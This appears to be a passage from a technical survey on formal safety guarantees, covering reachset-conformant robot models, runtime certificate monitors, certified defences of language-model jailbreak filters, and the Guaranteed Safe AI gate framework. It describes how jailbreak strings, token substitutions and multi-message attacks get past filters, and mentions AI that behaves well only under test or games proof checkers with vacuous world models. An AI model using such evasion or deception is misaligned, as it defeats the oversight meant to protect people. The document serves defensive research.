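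The value of M is the weak point. Ajeyemi and colleagues take it from the largest training error they report, measured on a grid of about 99,000 points, but the theorem requires a bound that holds at every state in the region. Suppose the grid points are 0.02 apart in each direction, and the difference between the two commands changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The error between grid points could then be 0.1 larger, and M would have to be 0.29.

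The same widening works for a physical system once η is known. But engineers can't place a real robot in every state on a grid and measure its rate of change, so they usually fit the disturbances to recorded runs.

### Fitting disturbances to recorded runs

Matthias Althoff, Hendrik Roehm and colleagues developed a form of the containment premise called reachset conformance. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of commands. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every test case and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

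To fit such a model, engineers keep its equations and choose the smallest disturbances that make it cover the data. Suppose a model predicts a vehicle's speed every 0.1 seconds. A disturbance can change the speed by up to α at each step, and the sensor can be wrong by up to ν, so after k steps the reachable set extends kα + ν either side of the prediction. If the largest recorded deviations after one, two and three steps are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 m/s, the fit has to satisfy

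α + ν ≥ 0.03, 2α + ν ≥ 0.04 and 3α + ν ≥ 0.05.

Of the choices that cover the data, α = 0.01 and ν = 0.02 make the three sets smallest in total. Finding these values is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of runs. The form of the model matters as much as the fit. A model without sensor error would need α = 0.03 to cover the same data, and after 50 steps its set would extend 1.5 m/s either side of the prediction instead of 0.52 m/s.

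Reachset conformance compares outputs one time step at a time, so not every property of the model transfers to the real system. Suppose a model's pendulum stays at an angle of either +a or −a, while the real pendulum swings from one to the other. Every real measurement lies in the model's reachable sets, so the model is conformant, even though the real pendulum violates the model's property that the angle never changes sign. Properties that link different times, such as the rule that a signal must rise again within two time units of a drop, need trace conformance, which is stricter and requires the model to reproduce each recorded run as a whole. Simulation conformance is stricter still and requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well.

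If the fit uses an outer bound on the model's reachable set, that bound can contain measurements the model cannot produce. A tighter reachability algorithm might later prove the model safe without covering those measurements. Lützow and Althoff therefore allow the transfer only if the safety proof uses the same algorithm as the fit, or a looser one.

### A robot arm that fitted models made unstable

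Liu, Schürmann and Althoff tried this on a real six-joint arm in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (2021). They recorded 33 minutes of movement, sampled every 4 milliseconds, and started a new test case at almost every sample, giving 497,880 per joint. They then fitted disturbances to six versions of the model. The simplest described only the arm's motion. The most detailed added the communication delay and the observer, a routine that estimates joint speeds from measured positions. For the first joint, these additions reduced their measure of the total size of the reachable sets almost fifteenfold, from 0.0322 to 0.0022.

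Each model covered all the recorded data, so Liu and colleagues used each one to design a new controller. They had tuned the original controller by hand to a natural frequency of 20, a measure of how stiffly it corrects errors. The simplest model gave 100 for the first joint. The real arm became unstable with the gains from models that left out the delay. The most detailed model gave 19, and it was the only one that still covered the arm's behaviour on a validation run with the first controller designed from it.

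Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to the real system, and the recorded runs had not excited the dynamics that the simple models lacked. A new controller takes the arm into situations that the old one avoided, so data recorded under the old controller may not cover them. Their remedy is to run each new controller, check whether the model fits the new data, and refit the model and redesign the controller if it does not. This means testing a possibly unstable controller on real hardware, which they acknowledge can be dangerous.

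*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the method to robots that touch objects. Its model switches between modes, each with its own disturbance sets.

### What wider sets cost

Stricter conformance usually requires larger disturbances. Lützow and colleagues compared the three conditions on a simulated quadrotor, using 200 runs for each fit. The reachset-conformant model did not reproduce any new run in full. The trace-conformant model reproduced 97% of new runs, with sets only 1% wider in each dimension. Simulation conformance made the sets 67% wider. A cruder method, which puts a box around the prediction errors at each step, reproduced only 91% of new runs, with sets 30% wider than the reachset-conformant model's.

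These figures are widths, and the number of false alarms caused by extra width depends on the system's clearances. Suppose a quadrotor's reachable set extends 0.7 m from its planned path and already contains all of the quadrotor's actual motion. A set 67% wider extends 1.17 m, so an obstacle 1 m from the path triggers a false alarm. If clearances on different routes are spread evenly between 0 and 5 m, the share of routes with an alarm rises from 14% to 23%, and all the additional alarms are false.

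Some widening is still necessary. Lützow and colleagues fit a nonlinear model through a linear approximation, then enlarge the model's disturbances to allow for the approximation error. When they omitted this enlargement for simulation conformance, the share of new quadrotor runs that the model reproduced fell from about 90% to 70% as they increased the real disturbances sixteenfold. With the enlargement, the share stayed at about 96%, but the sets were 7% to 30% larger.

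### What recorded runs can establish

A single run that leaves the reachable set refutes containment. Runs that stay inside the set can't prove containment, however many there are, because the next one may leave it, but they can be used to bound how often violations occur.

Suppose an engineer finalizes the model, then carries out n independent runs and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. With 300 runs the bound is 1%. Showing that at most one run in a million violates the model takes about three million runs without a violation. If the enlarged model is proved safe, the same bound applies to the rate of unsafe runs, because a run can be unsafe only if it leaves the model.

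The rule needs a correction when the engineer fits the disturbances to the same runs, because the fit then rules out violations in advance. Lützow and colleagues prove a bound that depends on d, the number of widths the fit can adjust. The chance that the true violation rate exceeds p is at most the chance of seeing fewer than d violations in n runs at rate p. For 95% confidence, this gives approximately:

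| Widths fitted | Bound on the violation rate | With 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4.7/n | 0.5% |
| 5 | 9.2/n | 0.9% |
| 7 | 11.8/n | 1.2% |

With one width, the bound is the same as for a model fixed in advance. Each extra width makes the fit more flexible and the evidence weaker.

Lützow and colleagues tested the bounds on recorded data from an industrial robot. They fitted seven widths to 200 half-second windows of movement. The theory guarantees that such a model covers about 97% of new windows on average, and the trace-conformant model covered 98%. With 95% confidence, the violation rate for a single fit of this kind is at most about 6%. All the windows came from 34 recorded trajectories, so these figures apply to further windows from the same trajectories and are weak evidence about a new kind of movement. The measurements were also filtered and taken every 0.1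 seconds, so they can miss a brief jerk.

Overlapping test cases make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the 497,880 test cases of Liu and colleagues, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.0006% on the violation rate, but cases that start 4 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. If the 33 minutes consisted of 200 separate ten-second movements, the bound would be 1.5%, and the correction for fitted widths would raise it further.

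All these bounds assume that the runs come from the same conditions as later use. Three thousand stops on a dry road provide no bound for ice. Deliberately difficult tests are good for finding violations, but Lützow and colleagues note that the bound then applies to the mixture of conditions the tester chose. If an engineer expects 1% of stops to be on ice, 3,000 representative runs would include about 30 icy stops, too few to bound the violation rate on ice below about 10%.

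### Checking the certificate while the system runs

When an engineer cannot show containment for every condition in advance, the system can check a smaller claim as it runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor for certificates such as barrier functions. At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the next few seconds, and verifies the certificate only there. If the check fails, it issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe, such as an emergency stop.

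Checking a certificate only in the predicted region can take much less computation. With 100 grid points along each dimension, checking the whole space for a system with six state variables takes a trillion points, while checking a single path through it takes only about 100. The predicted region is wider than a single path, so the actual reduction is smaller. Henzinger and colleagues report that in a case study of a satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

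The monitor has to warn early enough for the fail-safe to work. Let h be the time the fail-safe needs and ε the time between observations, and suppose each check takes less than ε. Each check then has to cover the next 2ε + h, since one interval can pass before its result is ready and another before the next result replaces it. A vehicle at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, so with observations every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover the next 4.2 seconds.

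Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result is reliable, provided the predicted region contains the system over that time. This still assumes containment, but only for a few seconds from a measured state instead of for every run from every permitted start. That assumption is much easier to satisfy when the fail-safe is quick. With η = 0.01 and L = 1, the model error is at most 0.0065 after half a second and 0.66 after 4.2 seconds. The monitor also uses the model to calculate whether the barrier function changes as required, so that calculation has to allow for disturbances too.

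The system can test the premise while running by checking whether each new measurement lies in its predicted region. A measurement outside that region shows that the model is wrong, and the safe response is to trigger the fail-safe at once. The fail-safe needs some margin because the prediction has already failed by then. It also needs its own safety proof, based on a model that holds in the conditions that triggered it. For example, if ice triggered the fail-safe, an emergency stop designed for dry roads would be little help.

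## Certificates for language models and their safety filters

For brakes, a nearby case is one with a slightly different deceleration. Text has no natural unit like this, so some researchers count edits to a prompt's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Others measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens or whole sentences inside a model.

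Most of these certificates are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The proof usually covers a filter that reads the prompt first, or a system that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, and rarely covers the language model itself.

### Counting edits

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and an attacker may replace up to three tokens. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions and almost 50,000³ ways to fill them, so the attacker can produce about 2 × 10¹⁹ altered prompts. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 600 years. These are still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of that length.

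An engineer can't tell from either number whether the certificate covers a paraphrase. "How long will I be contagious?" and "Will I be contagious for long?" mean nearly the same thing. If each word and the question mark is one token, they differ in six of seven positions, so a certificate for three substitutions doesn't cover the rewording. The same certificate covers replacing "wine" with "water" in "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", even though that may change the correct answer.

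### Erasing tokens that an attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a method that covers a set of this size with far fewer checks. It places a filter in front of the language model. In the simplest case, an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. It runs the filter on the received prompt and on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

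If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original, whatever the added tokens are. To cover tokens added anywhere in the prompt, the method tries deleting every set of up to d tokens. For three tokens added to a 100-token request, this takes about 182,000 checks and covers about 2 × 10¹⁹ attacked prompts.

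The share of harmful requests with a certificate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests, which does not depend on d. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the share was 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests.

Covering more added tokens takes longer and can cause false alarms, because the filter has to check more versions of each prompt and could wrongly flag any of them. Suppose it wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, independently each time. If it checked every version with up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, it would check 21 versions and reject about 2% of harmless prompts. If the deleted block of up to 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 120-token prompt, it would check 2,211 versions and reject 89%.

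Real filters do better than this because their errors on overlapping versions are not independent. For additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, the method accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When the added tokens could be anywhere, time was the tighter limit. Checking a prompt with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds for up to two added tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught over 90% of the attacks Kumar and colleagues tried. It has no certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the added tokens removed.

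The guarantee covers only additions. If the attacker also replaces or removes a word of the original request, that request may not be among the shortened versions.

### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

Many automated jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to the end of a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that, for some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the string's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

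Their system makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets the language model's response to every copy. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority. If α is the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy, the chance that the system returns a harmless response is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

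where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. If the attack is the last 100 characters of a 200-character prompt and the system replaces 20 characters in each copy, an average of ten replacements fall in the attack. If k is 5, α is about 99.6%, and a vote of ten copies almost always succeeds. If k is 12, α is about 24% and the vote succeeds only 7% of the time, so a single copy would be safer.

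Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, this guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack, and nobody can know k for an attack that has not been invented yet. A jailbreak written in ordinary language may survive many typing errors. The changes also affect honest users, and Robey and colleagues report a modest but non-negligible loss of performance on four standard language benchmarks.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting a share ε of the altered attacks succeed even after k changes. In the first example, with an ε of 5%, α is still at least about 95%, and a vote of ten copies still almost always succeeds. But ε has to be estimated from experiments with known attacks, and the paper assumes that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them.

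### Bounding a detector over embedding balls

The second kind of certificate avoids counting edits. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, bounds a classifier's output when every number in every token's embedding may change by up to δ. The classifier reads one token at a time and updates a state x:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ,

where uₜ is the embedding of token t. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most ‖A‖ and adds at most δ‖B‖, so after T tokens the state can be off by at most

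δ‖B‖(1 + ‖A‖ + … + ‖A‖ᵀ⁻¹).

Thapliyal trained two toxic-comment classifiers, one with a penalty that pushes ‖A‖ below 1 and one without. ‖A‖ is 0.999 for the first and 1.091 for the second, so for 64 tokens the sum in brackets is 62 and about 2,900, respectively. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that each could certify.

| δ | All comments, with penalty | All comments, no penalty | Toxic comments, with penalty |
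|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% | 58.8% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% | 23.5% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% | 5.9% |

The penalty did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but the radii are very small. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the typical distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and 0.001 only reaches the closest synonyms. The percentages for toxic comments are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests a very small sample.

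Thapliyal describes the intervals as exact and concludes that certification is impossible for long inputs when ‖A‖ is 1 or more. That conclusion holds only for this method, which puts a box around the state at every step and so causes the wrapping effect described earlier for rotating squares. If A rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it by 10%, ‖A‖ is 1.27 and the boxes grow without limit, but the true uncertainty stays bounded. The classifier without the penalty may therefore be more robust than it appears in the table.

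The certified fractions also come from a toy model whose state has eight numbers. The theorem does not cover the paper's actual jailbreak detector, which has 54,049 parameters and reads token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters. This detector caught 99.4% of the AdvBench requests and every jailbreak in a test with six families of fixed attacks. But when an attacker replaced tokens one at a time, 28 of 30 direct requests got past it, or all 30 if the attacker knew the detector's weights. At its default threshold, it flagged 56% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. With a higher threshold, it flagged only 1% of them and still caught 99% of the jailbreaks.

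A linear classifier applied to the average of the token embeddings matched or beat the detector on every detection measure. Such a classifier also has a simple certificate, although Thapliyal writes that it cannot offer one. If every number in every embedding changes by at most δ, then every number in the average also changes by at most δ, and the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

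### The embedding gap

Even a large certified ball may guarantee little about real text. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an "embedding gap" between regions of the embedding space and the sentences they are supposed to represent. Most points in the space are not the embedding of any sentence, so a ball around one sentence may contain no others, while sentences with the same meaning lie outside it. Or the ball may contain a sentence with a different meaning.

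Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot, and recognising medical questions. A small two-layer network classified each sentence from an embedding of 30 numbers. They recorded the share of regions that a verifier could certify and the share of reworded or misspelled versions of the original sentences that fell inside a region.

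| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number within 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Each number within 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewritten versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

In the first row, only 10 of the 11,209 new medical sentences fell inside any of the regions. A report that gave only the proof rate would make this result look like a success.

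### Building regions from real sentences

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Casadio and colleagues propose. They create versions of a sentence by introducing typing errors, changing words or rephrasing it, then compute the embedding of each version and draw a box around all the embeddings. They also rotate the box to align with the directions in which the versions differ most, which makes it smaller. These boxes are similar in volume to the 0.05 regions, or larger for medical questions, so the higher proof rate comes from their shape.

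Training the network on the worst points in the boxes improved the results further. The share of boxes that a complete verifier proved rose from 12% to 45% for robot questions and from 62% to 82% for medical ones. Ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each task. In a second experiment, a chatbot supplied the rephrasings, and the researchers discarded those whose embeddings were too far from the original's. The verifier then proved 73% of the medical boxes, and these contained 71% of the test sentences. For robot questions, both figures were 22%.

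The 71% figure probably overstates the share of real users' questions that the boxes would contain, because the same rewriting methods produced both the test sentences and the boxes. Some of the rewritten sentences also no longer fitted their original label. Two people checked 50 of the chatbot's rephrasings of robot questions and other sentences from that dataset, and one judged that 10 had this problem while the other counted 12. A box built around such sentences can include some from the wrong class, and the proof will then guarantee the wrong answer for them. Casadio and colleagues searched for boxes that contained a sentence from the other class and found at most 3 in 3,400. This is reassuring, but the search covered only sentences they had generated.

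The proof also covers only the last part of the filter. It takes as given the output of the embedding model, which has between 22 million and 2.7 billion parameters. A larger embedding model did not help, as the verifier proved 73% of the medical boxes with the smallest model and 25% with the largest.

### Checking the last layer of a larger filter

The same division allows a proof about the end of a much larger model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained filters based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The last layer of each takes a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, computes a weighted sum, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. If each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the smallest possible sum is

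Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where the wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant. If the score at this minimum is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags everything in the box.

The researchers drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. For all three filters, with one box or several, they found points inside the boxes that the filter would not flag. Such a point cannot be turned back into text, so it could have been a false alarm. But some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The failures were therefore real, although running the filter on those prompts would have revealed them without a proof.

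Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same representations and calculated how much of the probability lay above each filter's threshold. They repeated this with a second threshold, low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a test set. The last column below follows from the accuracy they report on 100 harmless prompts.

| Filter | Threshold | Probability above threshold | Harmless prompts flagged |
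|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 3% |

BERT's 100% is less impressive because the model would also block 59% of harmless prompts. These probabilities are also calculated for the fitted distribution, not for the prompts people will send. For example, Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 harmful test prompts, but its calculated probability is only 80%.

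### From a stable filter to harmless output

An edit certificate is valuable against automated attacks that add strings to a request. Suppose 1,000 attackers start from requests like those in AdvBench, and 600 append at most 20 tokens while 400 reword the request. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check guarantees about 552 rejections on average, which is 92% of the 600. It guarantees nothing about the other 448, though the filter may still catch many of them.

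An attacker may also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. *Conf-Guard* (2026) is designed to detect such attacks and offers a conformal guarantee. Like the quick check for smoothed classifiers, it uses a reference set to limit the error rate on average. The guarantee held in tests with a different embedding model, and the results changed little across ten random draws of the reference set. But the limit applies only to conversations similar to those in the reference set, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different.

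None of the filter certificates covers what the language model writes after the filter accepts a prompt. A model can give dangerous medical advice in reply to an innocent question, and a filter that reads only the question cannot detect this. SmoothLLM examines the responses, but its formula assumes the judge's decisions are correct. A proof that the output is harmless would need a definition of harm that a verifier can check. Kezins and colleagues define harm by a set of 10,000 toxic prompts, so their work gives no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the set, such as help with self-harm or violations of privacy.

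## Judging safety arguments for advanced AI that rest on such proofs

A proof about a prompt filter covers one part of an AI system, but some researchers want a proof about how a powerful AI system's actions will affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify using AI where a failure would be as serious as one in an aircraft or a nuclear power station. Testers can miss a dangerous behaviour, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it recognises a test.

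### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For the vehicle that brakes in front of a wall, the world model could be the equation of motion with braking anywhere between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s². The specification could be that the vehicle never reaches the wall, and the verifier could be a tool that bounds the stopping distance.

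The AI system acts on the world only through a gate. The gate releases an output, such as a control command or a program, only after the verifier has approved it. The AI system can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 5 in one column is not equivalent to level 5 in another. "Fuzzing" is an automated search for inputs that cause failures.

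| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
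| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Fuzzing that sees only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also looks inside the system |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
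| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only have to understand the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

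The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximate those effects conservatively, so that it gives an outer bound on the world's behaviour. Nobody can model people accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing them by a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set.

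### Where the perturbed guarantees enter

An unsat answer from a δ-complete solver, or an outer bound that stays clear of the unsafe set, is a level 9 result, meaning that the probability of failure is zero within the world model. After a δ-sat answer or an alarm, the gate has to block the output because it has no way to distinguish a false alarm from a real one. False alarms therefore make the AI system less useful but no more dangerous, unless people get tired of them and switch the gate off.

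World models can also contain outer bounds. In conformance testing, for example, engineers widen a model's disturbances until the model covers recorded runs, to try to make it conservative. If experts have audited the equations, the resulting model is close to level 3. Level 4 would require a proof from the laws of physics.

A certified radius formally gets level 5, the highest grade, because it needs no world model. The claim that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a ball is true whatever the world is like. But that answer can be wrong, and the claim covers only inputs and outputs, while safety usually depends on outcomes. If the certificate comes from averaging over noise, the safety argument also has to include the certificate's error rate. Certificates for prompt filters are weakest in the specification, at roughly level 2, because a learned model decides what counts as harmful.

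Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest how to include doubts about the world model in the final figure. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, a proof about n steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system meets the specification. With one step per second and an ε of 0.001, this is only 2.7% after an hour. With an ε of one in a million, it is 99.6% after an hour but practically zero after a year. To reach 99% for a whole year, ε has to be about three in ten billion. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, supporting such a figure would take about 300 years of one-second observations without an error. The formula is pessimistic, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm. Still, it favours short guarantees that the system renews as it runs.

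### Does the difficulty only move into the world model?

Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, think formal verification has uses but its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the Guaranteed Safe AI framework has only moved the problem "around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson objects that any guarantee will concern a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

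Ammann's main reply is that a model can be inexact and still correct. A model might only put a temperature below 50 degrees, but a proof can rely on that limit if it holds. The braking range of 4.9 to 5.1 works the same way. This answers the complaint that models are always simplified, but not Hatfield-Dodds's question of why anyone should believe the limit. One of Ammann's own examples illustrates the difficulty: a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the simulation has no certified error bound. Ammann suggests a monitor that switches to a backup controller when real measurements deviate from the model.

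Ammann and the original paper add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Threat modelling also relies on beliefs about the world, and a regulator can challenge those beliefs more easily when they are written down. This is a good reason to write world models, but it does not make any particular model correct.

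Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This conclusion is too strong, because the system can carry out a plan with a model that is right only about the path it takes, while a verifier trying to rule out harm needs one that is right about every path the system could take.

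Dickson also objects that a guarantee would need detailed and complete data about the starting state. Ammann can fully answer this, because a proof can begin with a set of states, as every reachable-set method does. Starting from a set makes the result wider, especially when trajectories diverge, and Ammann recommends the approach for domains that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

Another objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The gate avoids this problem by checking outputs instead of the network. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also co-authors of the framework, want engineers to design systems to be verifiable from the start. They propose replacing neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary programs that a verifier can handle.

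Designing a network for verification can help, as it did with the LipNeXt image classifiers, but their certificates cover only an image's label. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best, and a proof cannot settle that question. But Hatfield-Dodds is too pessimistic on one point, because a proof about real numbers is relevant to a floating-point network if the margin exceeds a proved bound on rounding error.

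A proof about software also may not cover the physical machine that runs it. Dickson notes that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but none about the landing. A short circuit could still have made the software fail. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore extend proofs to the sensors and chips.

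A remaining question is whether a buyer's machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can show that a program has not changed since someone verified it. Authentication alone cannot rule out a manufacturing defect, and Ammann accepts that the hardware must also be trustworthy.

Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simple backup controller can always take over. The verifier then only checks that the backup could still save the system after the next two steps.

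Suppose an AI system drives the vehicle at 20 m/s towards the wall, with steps of 0.1 seconds and braking of at least 4.9 m/s². If it commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle will have moved 4.1 m after two steps, will be travelling at 20.6 m/s, and will need another 43.3 m to stop. The gate allows the command if the wall is 48 m away and brakes if it is 47 m away. At 47 m it would still allow a constant speed, which needs only 44.8 m. The check doesn't need to predict what the AI system will do later. It works because stopping is safe, but some actions, such as releasing a pathogen or publishing a secret, have no such backup because nobody can undo them.

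### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives the length of the proofs, which is 900 times that of the seL4 proof. At the seL4 rate, they would have taken 18,000 person-years, though lines written by people and by machines are not directly comparable.

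Readers can accept these results without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The theorems are also about compiled code, the form that a processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler is faulty.

A proof checker verifies that a theorem follows from its assumptions, even if those assumptions make the theorem useless. Suppose an AI system writes both the world model and the proof for a braking controller, and the model requires braking to be at least 5 m/s² and at most 4.9 m/s². No vehicle can satisfy both conditions, so every safety property holds trivially in the model, and the checker will accept a proof that the vehicle never hits the wall. A system trained to get proofs accepted could produce such a model without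 anyone intending it. Checking the model against recorded runs would expose this error, because the model cannot reproduce any of them. Finding subtler errors takes a person who understands the assumptions. For this reason, Ammann opposes fully automating the writing of the world model and wants experts to write it with the help of narrow AI tools.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. The 2026 proofs confirm that AI can help with proving, but they do not test that doubt, because they concern a processor, which follows published rules, whereas a power grid or a human body has to be measured.

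### ARIA's programme and developers' safety documents

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the framework into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced nine UK teams that would develop quantitative guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). The programme has since changed direction twice.

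In late 2025, ARIA stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because Dalrymple had come to expect that frontier models would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million for that phase went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Then ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects worth £22 million, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end.

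In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gates, but timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The whole framework is limited because a gate offers no protection against an AI system run without one.

ARIA says the move to cybersecurity was a response to the speed of AI progress, so the move is not evidence that modelling physical systems has failed. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme ends in 2027. The thesis also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

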